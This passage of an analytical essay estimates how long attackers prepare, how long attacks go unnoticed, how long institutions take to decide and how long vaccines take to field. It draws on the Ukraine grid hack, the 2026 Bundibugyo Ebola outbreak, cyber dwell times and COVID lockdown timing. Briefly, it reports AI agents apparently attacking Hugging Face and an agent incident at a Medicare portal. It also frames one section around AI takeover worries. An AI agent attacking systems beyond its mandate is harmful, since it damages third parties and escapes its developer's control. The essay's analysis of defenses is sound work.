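Real industrial sabotage has taken much longer than 20 hours to prepare. On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, an information-sharing center for the electricity industry, and SANS, a cybersecurity training organization, found that weaknesses in the companies' networks would have let the attackers stay inside for six months or more before acting. The investigators considered this long reconnaissance the attackers' strongest capability, ahead of their tools and technical expertise. It let them learn how the companies ran their systems and strike all three within 30 minutes.

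The companies restored power within several hours, after switching to manual operation. Robert Lee, one of the investigators, said in Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* that six months or more of work had achieved only a partial outage. Two months after the attack, the companies were still running their networks under constraints.

If restoring power counts as the defense, the attackers took about six months longer to prepare than the companies took to respond, so the attack-defense gap was about negative six months. Customers lost power anyway, because the companies did not know an attack was coming.

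AI could probably shorten the six months, since much of the work was learning how unfamiliar systems behaved. It is hard to tell by how much, because some of the time may have gone into waiting for a good moment or avoiding detection, and the attackers had three companies to study.

### When the attacker's bottlenecks protect the defender

One objection to the argument from slow defenses is that attackers face physical bottlenecks too, and these cases support it. A group that wants a biological weapon needs a laboratory, practice and time for tests. If AI can't remove those delays, the attack may not be fast.

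The objection holds when the physical part of the attack is long and the defender knows to start early. Suppose an attack takes 400 days to prepare, 350 of them physical, and the defense takes 300 days to field. If both sides start together and the defender decides at once, the defense is ready 100 days before the attack. If k is 10, the attacker's 50 days of thinking shrink to five and preparation takes 355 days. The defense is still ready 55 days before the attack, even if AI does not speed it up.

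The argument that physical work delays attackers enough to close the gap between attack and defense fails for attacks that are almost entirely software, since they need little physical work. It is also weaker than it looks in many physical domains, because attackers and defenders rarely face equal amounts of physical work. A saboteur may need only one successful attack, while the defender may have to make and install thousands of parts, and has to show that they are safe. The attacker's bottlenecks close the gap only if they last about as long as the defender's.

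Secrecy weakens the objection further, because the formula for a surprise attack doesn't include preparation time. Even discovering the plan before launch may not close the window. If the defender learns of the 400-day attack in the example on day 250, it has 150 days of warning, and the window is still 150 days.

While an attacker prepares in secret, the defender feels no pressure to respond. Nobody loses patience, holds hearings or demands a bigger budget, as people might if a rival were openly building a weapon. The longer the attacker takes, the more warning time the defender unknowingly loses, when it could have been working on a countermeasure.

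A longer preparation still gives the defender more chances to discover the plan. Suppose the defender has a 5 percent chance of discovering it each month, independent of the other months. The chance of discovery is then about 95 percent over five years, but 26 percent over six months. By shortening preparation, AI makes it more likely that an attack will come as a surprise.

Secrecy also hinders the attacker. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert weapons programs struggle more than open ones because secrecy keeps scientists from sharing what they know. An AI model that answers technical questions might reduce this disadvantage by partly replacing the colleagues a covert group can't consult, but nobody in the trial by Hong and colleagues worked under such conditions.

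With software, the attacker can also prepare exploits early and hold them until they are needed. Ablon and Bogart estimated that a zero-day exploit and the flaw behind it last 6.9 years on average after the flaw's discovery, and that outsiders find and disclose only about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile in a year. An attacker with such a stockpile has done much of the preparation before a crisis begins.

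Defenders are also more likely to discover a plan if someone is looking for signs of it. The Ukrainian companies had six months to notice the intruders, but according to the press reports that E-ISAC and SANS reviewed, they did not appear to have any way of continuously monitoring the networks that controlled their equipment.

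## Estimating how long an attack goes unnoticed

The detection delay D ends when the defender recognizes that an attack is under way, but recognition often comes in stages. First, someone notices an anomaly, such as a cluster of unexplained deaths. A test or investigation then confirms an outbreak or intrusion. Investigators may take longer to identify the pathogen or software flaw, or to find out who was responsible.

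These stages came on different dates in the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The outbreak was natural, but doctors would have to notice a biological attack in much the same way. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs its first weeks from official reports. On May 5, an alert on social media described unusual deaths in Mongbwalu, a mining area. On May 14, the national laboratory in Kinshasa found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 blood samples. On May 15, genetic sequencing identified the species as Bundibugyo virus.

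Each date made a different response possible. Hospitals could have isolated patients and protected their staff based on the deaths alone. Finding an ebolavirus gave officials a reason to trace contacts and make burials safer. Vaccine developers had to know the species, because no licensed vaccine protects against Bundibugyo. Estimating D therefore requires knowing what information a response depends on. Masks and isolation may depend on the first anomaly, while a vaccine depends on the identity of the pathogen.

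### The test that could not find the virus

The most common test in Ebola outbreaks is GeneXpert, a cartridge-based machine that small laboratories can run. According to MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), the machine's Ebola cartridge detects only the Zaire species, which has dominated past outbreaks. Bundibugyo virus is genetically different enough for the cartridge to miss it.

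Health workers sent 20 samples to the provincial laboratory in Bunia, and all 20 tested negative on GeneXpert (WHO, 2026). Early tests for malaria, cholera, plague, dengue and several other diseases were also negative. Akande, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, point out that the Ebola test worked as its makers intended. They suggest that the negative result may still have made doctors less likely to suspect Ebola and more likely to diagnose something like malaria, which has similar early symptoms.

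The Bunia laboratory had no sequencing equipment. The head of the national laboratory, quoted in Dawn's *flawed tests and funerals allowed ebola to spread undetected in congo* (2026), said that only Kinshasa and Goma could do that work, and rebels controlled Goma. The samples went to Kinshasa, a journey Akande and colleagues put at about 3,000 kilometers. Once they arrived, sequencing identified the virus within 16 hours.

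Tests that could detect Bundibugyo already existed. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), an update from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, describes one that gives a result in about an hour without a conventional laboratory. If a suitable test had been in Bunia and someone had thought to use it, it could have saved all the time spent sending samples to Kinshasa. Speeding up the analysis in Kinshasa could have saved less than a day.

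### Twenty days or twelve weeks

The length of the delay depends heavily on when one starts counting. The table shows the number of days to May 14, when the laboratory in Kinshasa first detected the virus.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days until May 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated first human infection | About February 19 | 84 |
| Start of public fear over a series of deaths in Mongbwalu | March 30 | 45 |
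| First documented symptoms, in a health worker | April 24 | 20 |
| Alert on social media | May 5 | 9 |
| Official alert to the province | May 8 | 6 |

Akem and Oben give the last three dates. WHO put the delay from first symptoms to confirmation at four weeks, and IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026) repeated that figure, but the dates in WHO's account are 19 or 20 days apart. The March date comes from a Red Cross report described in allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months*. The people in that report had symptoms that matched Ebola, but nobody has shown that they had the virus.

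Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) estimated the February date in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*. They simulated outbreaks that each began with one infected person, and kept 500 that had caused a first death by April 24 and 50 deaths by May 24. In half of these, the first infection fell between February 1 and March 8. If the true number of deaths by May 24 was 200 instead of 50, the median date of the first infection moves back to January 29.

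Genetic evidence also points to an early start. ERR's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid*, a report in Estonian, describes a Nature Medicine study that compared 21 virus genomes from patients. The genomes differed at 25 places, and nine of those changes matched the pattern left by a human enzyme that attacks viruses. The virus had therefore probably been spreading between people since January or February. The researchers could not date the start precisely because they had so few genomes, all from May.

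Even the later dates are somewhat uncertain. Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew, in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa*, put the first confirmed death on April 20, four days before the first documented symptoms in the other accounts.

Since D starts at launch, the 84 days are the closest equivalent to an attack's detection delay. Counting from the official alert would give only six days. The 84 days may overstate the delay for an attack that infected many people at once, because clinics would see a cluster of cases sooner than if the disease spread from one person. They may also overstate it for a country with better laboratories and no armed conflict.

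### When people spread a disease before they feel ill

Ebola is easier to notice than some diseases. WHO says that symptoms of Bundibugyo virus disease appear two to 21 days after infection and that people usually can't infect others before symptoms start. Nearly everyone who spreads the virus is therefore visibly ill or dead, so a clinic could in principle notice them. The outbreak stayed hidden because doctors mistook the illness for something else.

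A disease that spreads before symptoms appear can escape even perfect diagnosis. Suppose infections double every d days and symptoms take s days to appear. The people who are ill today caught the disease at least s days ago, and the number of infections has since grown by a factor of

2^(s/d)

If infections double every three days and symptoms take five days to appear, there are about three infections for every person who has fallen ill. If symptoms take 30 days, there are about 1,000, so when a hospital raised the alarm at its tenth patient, roughly 10,000 people would already be infected. HIV is the best-known natural example of a long delay, although it spread far more slowly. People carry it for years without serious illness, and it had been spreading for decades when doctors first described AIDS in 1981.

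Hiring more doctors or sending patients' samples to a laboratory faster would not remove this delay, because there are no patients yet. Surveillance has to test people who feel well, or traces they leave behind.

### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

An ordinary genetic test looks for a sequence chosen in advance, so it finds only what its designers expected. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, and software compares them with known genomes. Researchers in the Nature Medicine study used a form of this sequencing to recover whole Bundibugyo genomes from patients' samples after some rapid tests gave invalid results.

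For early warning, laboratories can apply the method to city wastewater, waste from aircraft toilets or nasal swabs from arriving travelers. Wastewater covers many people cheaply, including those without symptoms, but very little of the genetic material in it comes from the virus being sought. In a 2023 preprint on wastewater sequencing, Simon Grimm and colleagues estimated how much would come from the virus behind COVID-19 in a week when 1 percent of the population caught it. Across the studies they compared, the estimates ranged from about four fragments in ten billion to about two in ten million, so a laboratory may have to read billions of fragments to find a few from the virus. They also estimated the cost of detecting a similar virus before 0.01 percent of the population had been infected. That threshold was a design target that no working system had been shown to meet.

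The doubling time of an outbreak converts a threshold like this into days. In a city of ten million, 0.01 percent is 1,000 people. If one person starts the outbreak and infections double every three days, the total reaches 1,000 on day 30. It would not reach the threshold of a less sensitive system that needed 1 percent, or 100,000 people, until day 50. If collecting, sequencing and analyzing the sewage samples takes a week, the more sensitive system raises its first alarm on day 37, when about five times as many people have the disease as on day 30.

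Any advantage these systems have over waiting for patients to fall ill depends on the length of the symptom-free period. If it lasts 30 days, the tenth patient falls ill around day 40. The more sensitive system would detect the attack about three days before that, while the less sensitive one would give no earlier warning. The real advantage could be much larger, because doctors may take weeks to recognize that ten patients have the same new disease. If symptoms appear after five days, the tenth patient falls ill around day 15, and a competent hospital could raise the alarm three weeks before either system.

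The calculation for travelers is simpler. If a share p of travelers carry the virus and a laboratory tests n of them, the chance that at least one carrier is in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The laboratory must swab about 300 travelers to have a 95 percent chance of including a carrier when 1 percent are infected, and about 3,000 when 0.1 percent are. These numbers are minimums because a carrier's swab may hold too little virus to detect, and travelers may come from places the outbreak has not reached.

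Finding an unfamiliar sequence does not show whether it is dangerous. Sewage is full of viruses that nobody has described, so analysts also look for a sequence that becomes more common each week, or for signs of engineering. Results can also be slow. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* lists alerts from March and April 2026 in and around the Congo. One alert concerned 35 people in Burundi with an undiagnosed illness, five of whom died. Tests for more than 200 pathogens were negative, and metagenomic sequencing was still pending.

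### Intruders in computer networks

Security companies measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the investigations that Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days.

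The long stays often involved equipment such as routers, which usually can't run the software that watches ordinary computers for intruders. Organizations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases and got it from outside in the rest.

Two earlier attacks went unnoticed for even longer. SolarWinds sells software that companies and governments use to manage their networks. According to the company's timeline, intruders entered its systems in September 2019, and in March 2020 it unknowingly began sending customers updates that contained a hidden way in. As many as 18,000 customers downloaded one. FireEye, a security company, discovered this in December 2020 while investigating the theft of its own hacking tools. By then the intruders had gone unnoticed for about 15 months, and the tainted updates for almost nine.

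Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the American government links to China. In February 2024, American agencies said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications systems, which the agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt in a crisis. The group mostly used tools already on its victims' computers, so its activity looked like ordinary administration.

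Dwell time equals D only if the harm starts when the intruder arrives. This is roughly true of spying, because the intruder can start stealing information at once. In sabotage, as in the Ukrainian attack, the months inside a network count as preparation time, and the attack itself may be obvious within minutes. Volt Typhoon's five years therefore count as warning time that the defenders lost.

Two incidents involving AI agents in 2026 had different delays. The first involved a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance program, on June 18. The agent's developer learned of it in August and the government on September 10, 84 days after it happened. D therefore depends on whether the defender is the developer, who can stop the agent, or the government, which can secure the portal. The second was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging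 Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 technical report.

### Early alarms and false alarms

A defender can usually shorten D by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but more of the alarms will be false. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose health officials examine 10,000 clusters of unexplained illness in a year, and one of them is an attack. Their screening method flags 95 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless clusters. It will flag about 100 harmless clusters and probably the attack, so about one alarm in 106 is real. A stricter rule might flag 60 percent of attacks and only 0.01 percent of harmless clusters. More than a third of its alarms would be real, but it would miss four attacks in ten until they grew large enough for someone to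 notice.

If officials retest every flagged cluster with an independent and equally accurate method, one harmless cluster remains flagged on average, and nearly half of the remaining alarms are real. But the second test takes time. In the Ebola outbreak, it meant sending samples to Kinshasa. Independence matters because running the same GeneXpert cartridge twice would have given two negative results.

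The balance changes once officials know that an outbreak is under way, because more of the suspicious cases are then real. Akem and Oben report that on May 18, investigators in Ituri province judged 53 of the 54 alerts they investigated to be consistent with Ebola. By May 27, with surveillance covering a wider area, the figure was 51 of 98, and 19 percent of the samples that laboratories had analyzed were positive. Officials could not expect rates this high in an ordinary week, when they do not know of any outbreak.

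Four alerts of possible hemorrhagic fever, including the one in Burundi, came from the wider region before the outbreak was confirmed. A lockdown after each alert would have been very costly, but sending each set of samples for broader testing would have been fairly cheap. An early alarm is therefore most useful when it triggers a response that officials can afford to repeat many times. Kutscher similarly advises network security teams to treat even minor alerts as urgent. Intruders now often pass their access to a second group, and the median time between break-in and handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

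### Attacks that nobody has found

Mandiant's median of 14 days is probably too low a value of D for cyberattacks, because it covers only intrusions that someone found, and the ones still hidden tend to be the longest.

Suppose 11 intruders enter different networks. Defenders find seven of them, after 5, 8, 11, 14, 20, 60 and 122 days, which gives a median of 14 days. The other four remain hidden after more than a year. The median for all 11 is 60 days, and the average is unknown because nobody knows when defenders will find the last four.

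Poor records can lower the published figures further. Kutscher notes that many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, so after a 400-day intrusion they may have no record of how it began. An investigator who treated the oldest surviving trace as the start would record an intrusion of about 90 days.

For the same reason, a rising median doesn't necessarily mean that defenders are getting worse. It can also rise because they have started finding old intrusions that they used to miss. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase from 11 to 14 days largely to long-hidden intrusions that use routers and similar equipment. Either more intruders are hiding this way or investigators are finding more of them, and the median doesn't show which.

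The overall median also mixes attackers with different aims. Criminals who demand a ransom have to reveal themselves to get paid, so their stays are often short. A state preparing to disable a rival's power grid has good reason to stay hidden, so the 122 days for espionage, or Volt Typhoon's five years, is a better starting point for the attacker in the argument from slow defenses. Both figures, however, come only from intruders who were eventually caught.

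## Estimating how long institutions take to decide

After someone recognizes an attack, the people in charge still have to order a response. The decision delay C is the time from the day adequate evidence reaches them to the day they give that order. The date of the order is usually on record, but the date adequate evidence reached them is a matter of judgment, and people argue about it afterwards because it determines who was late.

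Prime Minister Boris Johnson, for example, ordered Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown on March 23, 2020. SAGE, the committee of scientists that advised ministers, first met on January 22, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the report of the official inquiry that Hallett chaired. England had its first COVID-19 death on March 5. By March 13, it was clear that the country had several times more cases than officials had thought, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. C was 61, 18 or 10 days, depending on which of these dates is used as the start.

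Hindsight favors early dates for when an institution was first warned, because an investigator knows which warning came true, while officials at the time also had warnings about things that never happened. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) explains that leaders can still be surprised after a warning because it came too early, described something that seemed improbable, or competed with more immediate threats.

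Some researchers give governments a grace period. *To Procrastinate or Not to Procrastinate*, a modeling study of COVID-19, allows two weeks from the first outbreak for observation and counts only later weeks as delay. An estimate of the exposure window has to include the grace period, even if leaving it out may be fair to the officials, because infections that double every three days grow 25-fold in two weeks.

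### Ten days in March

The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, on about March 16, when the government introduced only advisory restrictions. C would then have been three days instead of ten, and England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by July 1.

That figure came from modeling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Knock, Whittles and colleagues, who included Ferguson, reported matching numbers in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). They fitted a transmission model to data on deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibodies in England's seven health regions, then changed the lockdown date in the model. Starting a week earlier cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 percent credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). Starting a week later raised them to 132,800.

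*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a different model, which moved both lockdown and voluntary distancing a week earlier and gave 34,000 fewer deaths by June 1. The earlier start also cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. If that is right, delaying lockdown did not protect the economy either.

Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the inquiry had treated speculative modeling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). The chair was more cautious in the statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, saying that the failure to lock down earlier "may have cost lives" and that "the evidence suggests" a figure of 23,000. The inquiry did not claim that the pandemic's final death toll would have been lower. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown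 could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn controls also came earlier.

People also dispute what ministers knew. Dominic Cummings, then Johnson's chief adviser, says that experts "advised us to do almost nothing", according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The inquiry partly agrees. Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that it found that containment had failed by March 12, and that the scientists did not advise a change because they didn't know how widely the virus had spread. If so, some of the lost time belongs under detection delay. The choice of heading doesn't change the exposure window, as long as each day is counted only once.

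### Why governments waited again in the autumn

The delay can be measured more cleanly in the second wave because the advice was dated. SAGE proposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown on September 21, 2020, and England's second lockdown began on November 5, 45 days later. The Welsh government received advice on October 5 that it needed further restrictions and began a two-week lockdown on October 23, 18 days later.

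Officials took longer to decide than in March, even though they had more tests and knew far more about the disease. Infections were growing more slowly, which may have made waiting look safer. But because the delay grew as the evidence improved, doubt about the evidence cannot fully explain it.

Unclear authority also causes delay. Hallett reports that David Crossman, the Scottish government's chief health scientist, was sometimes unsure where he fitted into the advisory structure. In London, new ministerial groups replaced part of the old system in mid-March 2020, and for about two months it was less clear how scientific advice reached them.

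Legal limits can delay an order or the information behind it. England's first lockdown rules gained legal force on March 26, three days after Johnson told people to stay at home. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept American intelligence agencies and police from sharing information in time.

When several bodies must agree, the slowest or most reluctant can determine how quickly they decide. Northern Ireland's politically divided executive agreed to four weeks of restrictions in October 2020 after advice that it needed six. England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization (WHO).

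The political risk to the leader making the decision is harder to document, since few leaders admit to considering it. Voters can see which businesses a lockdown closed, but no one can identify the people it saved. Leaders therefore have a personal reason to wait until the danger is obvious, which makes the response late.

### Moving American controls by a week

Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020), in *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, estimated how earlier action would have changed the US epidemic. They modeled infections in 3,142 counties, using data on people's movements, and inferred how fast the virus spread in each place as controls took effect from March 15. They then reran the simulation with the same changes in the rate of spread starting one or two weeks earlier.

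In the preprint of the study, imposing controls one week earlier would have cut reported deaths by May 3 by about 35,000, or 54 percent, and two weeks earlier by about 58,000, or 89 percent. In the New York metropolitan area, one week would have prevented 86 percent of deaths. The preprint also included a simulation in which controls were relaxed in May. Taking three weeks instead of two to respond to the rebound added about 32,000 deaths by July 1. Cases kept falling for almost two weeks after the relaxation, so officials watching the daily numbers would have thought all was well.

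These simulations assume that people would have obeyed the same orders a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who was ill. According to the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's review of the preprint, *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, the model also lumps all control measures together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

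The claim that a week's delay roughly doubled deaths rests on models of how infections grow, and comparisons between real places do not confirm it. The USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute, describes a study that did not find lower excess deaths in the countries or American states that ordered people to stay at home earlier. That may be because places with worse outbreaks tended to act first, or because people stayed at home before they were told to.

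### Declaring an emergency is only one decision

WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak on March 23, 2014. It declared an international emergency 138 days later, on August 8, when more than 900 people had died. The delay was nearly seven weeks if counted from late June, when Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 showed that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in early June. Some worried that it would anger the affected countries or damage their economies.

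In 2026 the declaration came much faster. The laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus on May 15, and WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) declared emergencies at about the same time. On August 24, The Independent Panel, a group that reviews pandemic preparedness, wrote in *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026) that 100 days had passed since the declarations. By then the outbreak was the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak on record, with more than 5,500 confirmed infections and 2,640 deaths.

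A declaration of this kind asks governments and donors to act, but each must then make its own decision. By August 23, donors had pledged $1.3 billion and paid out $333 million, against a plan that needed $518 million by the end of November. Treatment of patients had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed. The published totals leave out American aid and differ from Africa CDC's figures. Some practical measures were also late. *Ebola at 100 Days* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that WHO's new and revised recommendations in late August included faster customs clearance for supplies and safe corridors for health workers.

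If C covered only the few days before the declaration, the institutions would therefore seem to have decided quickly. For the exposure window, C should end when someone orders and pays for the particular defense.

The 7-1-7 public health target, which Thomas Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids some of this trouble by timing actions instead of announcements. Under the target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authorities within one more day, and complete a set of early response actions within another seven. These actions include sending out investigators, confirming the disease in a laboratory and starting to treat patients. The last seven days include both the decision and the start of fielding.

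Aaron Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The countries met the detection target in 54 percent of events, the notification target in 71 percent, the response target in 49 percent and all three in 27 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that once authorities know about an outbreak, they take more than a week to complete the first steps about half the time.

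### When acting fast was a mistake

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an American army base, died of a type of influenza that normally infects pigs. Tests suggested that as many as 230 soldiers had caught it. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and on March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government halted the program in December.

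Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), criticized officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject it. Manufacturers had to start in the spring to have doses by the autumn, but nobody had to decide in March whether to use them. If the government had stored the vaccine and watched for new cases, it would have seen none. Splitting a decision this way lets officials start the slow work on weak evidence and leave the risky or unpopular step for later.

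### How long it pays to wait

Waiting is worthwhile if what officials might learn is worth more than the harm that builds up meanwhile. Suppose the threat is real with probability p. Responding costs K whether or not it is real. If it is real, an immediate response still leaves harm H, and this harm doubles for every d days that officials wait. After w days they will know for certain whether the threat is real. Waiting is then better than acting at once if

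(1 − p)K > pH(2^(w/d) − 1)

The left side is the expected saving from not responding to a false alarm, and the right side is the expected extra harm. The longest wait worth accepting is

w = d × log₂(1 + (1 − p)K / (pH))

Suppose p is 20 percent, K is $100 billion and H is $50 billion. If harm doubles every week, officials gain by waiting for the answer only if it arrives within 22 days. If harm doubles every three days, the limit is 9.5 days, so a two-week test is too slow to be worth waiting for. If the threat has a 50 percent chance of being real, the limit at three-day doubling falls to less than five days.

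The formula overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the answer will be certain and that responding late is no worse than responding early. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* similarly argues that learning more before choosing a response sometimes helps, but that an epidemic growing as quickly as COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn. In the 1976 swine flu outbreak, by contrast, the virus did not spread beyond the base, so each week of waiting did very little harm.

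If the response is cheaper, with K at $1 billion instead of $100 billion, the longest worthwhile wait at three-day doubling falls to about eight hours. Officials should therefore take such steps immediately and deliberate only about expensive ones.

### Defenders who have to obey the law

Some people who worry about AI takeover argue that lawful defenders have a built-in disadvantage. An attacker can break into other people's computers, spend stolen money and deceive anyone in the way, while a defender needs the owner's permission or a court order to enter the same computers and has to hire staff and buy equipment through proper channels. An equally capable AI does not remove the defender's disadvantage if it answers to people who are legally responsible for what it does. A defender that ignored the law might also lose public support.

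However, lawful defenders can use resources that attackers have to steal or do without, such as public money, police, broadcasters and the cooperation of other governments. They can also change the law, sometimes quickly. In March 2020, Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in six days.

Legal process can both slow a defense and make it more powerful, as a case from computer security shows. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting flaws in its Exchange email servers, often leaving behind a hidden way back in. About six weeks later, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed these back doors from hundreds of privately owned American computers, with a court's permission but without asking the owners first. The hackers had needed no such permission, but it allowed the FBI to do what no private defender lawfully could. The law did not cause the whole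 delay, because part of the six weeks went into letting owners clean up their own machines.

The argument is strongest where the harm takes hours and the defense means interfering with other people's property. It is weaker for a vaccine or a new machine part, where a few weeks of legal work may be short compared with the time needed to field the defense. A rival state will also have lawyers, committees and nervous officials, but they deliberate while it prepares the attack, so their delays don't help a defender taken by surprise.

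### Whether AI advice would shorten the delay

AI could reduce the doubt about evidence by analyzing test results and forecasts in minutes. How much time this saves depends on what else causes the delay. If a decision takes four days of analysis and six days of argument among ministers, making the analysis ten times faster cuts the total from ten days to 6.4. In Wales, the 18-day delay began after the advice had arrived, so faster advice would have made the delay start earlier but not necessarily shortened it.

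AI advice also raises its own doubts. Suppose a health minister gets AI advice in the morning that a cluster of pneumonia cases comes from an engineered virus and that she should close the airports by noon. She will want to know who has checked this, how often the model has been wrong, and who will take the blame if it is wrong now. Large attacks are rare, so the model can't have much of a track record on them. Checking with a second model helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors.

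Letting the AI act without asking would remove most of the delay. Some companies already give security software advance approval to disconnect a suspicious computer, which is easy to accept when someone can reconnect it an hour later. Advance approval is much harder to accept for airports or a national power grid, where an attacker who learned what triggers the response could stage a false alarm and trick the defender into doing the damage.

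## Estimating how long a vaccine takes to reach people

For a vaccine, the fielding time L runs from the order to develop it until enough people are immune. Design can take up a tiny part of that time. The American drug company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, according to *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a progress report from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemics. American regulators authorized the vaccine 11 months later. A year after that, more than nine in ten people in the world's poorest countries had not received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

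### What each step has to establish

| Step | What it has to establish | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | Which pathogen is causing the disease, and what its genes are | Planning for trials |
| Design | Which part of the pathogen to show the immune system, and in what form | Talks with regulators, orders for materials |
| Clinical-grade material | That a factory can make pure, sterile and consistent doses | Animal tests |
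| Animal tests | That the vaccine is not toxic and produces an immune response | Production of the first doses |
| Phase 1 trial | That a few dozen healthy adults tolerate it and respond to it | Preparation of the efficacy trial, further production |
| Efficacy trial | That vaccinated people fall ill less often than others | Mass production, regulators' review of earlier data |
| Authorization | That the benefits outweigh the risks, and that the factory's product matches the one in the trial | Mass production, training of vaccinators |
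| Mass production | That factories can make enough doses without losing quality | Every step after design, if someone will pay |
| Delivery | That doses arrive in good condition and people accept them | Only the preparations can start early |

A Phase 2 trial, which checks safety and immune response in more people, often comes between Phase 1 and the efficacy trial. Developers can merge it with the efficacy trial into a single Phase 2/3 study.

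Producing doses "at risk" means making them before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. The buyer may have to throw them away, but if the trials go well, doses are ready to use. When a response needs few doses, production then adds nothing to the total time.

Human trials are harder to overlap, because nobody should give a new vaccine to thousands of people before a few dozen have tolerated it. IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026) describes how the University of Oxford arranged the first human trial of a Bundibugyo vaccine, with 50 healthy adults. Ten of them get the vaccine first, and researchers review their safety data before giving the other 40 either the vaccine or a salt-water placebo. The researchers record all health problems for 28 days after the injection and serious ones until December 2027. An efficacy trial can start based on the early data while the long follow-up continues.

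The efficacy trial has to wait for people to fall ill. Vaccine efficacy is

1 − (share of vaccinated people who fall ill) / (share of unvaccinated people who fall ill)

Moderna's COVID-19 trial had about 30,000 participants in two equal groups. In total, 11 vaccinated people and 185 people on placebo fell ill, so efficacy was 1 − 11/185, or 94 percent. How long a trial takes to collect enough cases depends on how common the disease is. If 0.1 percent of 15,000 people on placebo fall ill each week, that group has 150 cases after ten weeks. If the disease is a hundred times rarer, reaching 150 cases takes 1,000 weeks.

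Researchers can shorten the wait for trial results by testing the vaccine in people at unusually high risk. In a ring trial, they enroll the contacts of each confirmed patient. If 2 percent of unvaccinated contacts fall ill, 2,500 of them will produce 50 cases. In a population where only 0.1 percent fall ill, the trial would need 50,000 unvaccinated people to produce as many cases.

People still have to wait after a vaccine is authorized, because immunity takes time to develop. Moderna's two doses were given four weeks apart, and people counted as fully vaccinated two weeks after the second. IPPS notes that Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species of Ebola, produces no antibodies for about the first ten days.

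### COVID-19 and Bundibugyo side by side

The table compares Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine with the response to the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak. Days are counted from the publication of the coronavirus's sequence for COVID-19 and from WHO's emergency declaration for Bundibugyo. The COVID-19 coverage figures include all manufacturers' vaccines.

| Milestone | Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Bundibugyo vaccines |
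|---|---|---|
| Starting point | January 11, 2020 (day 0) | May 17, 2026 (day 0) |
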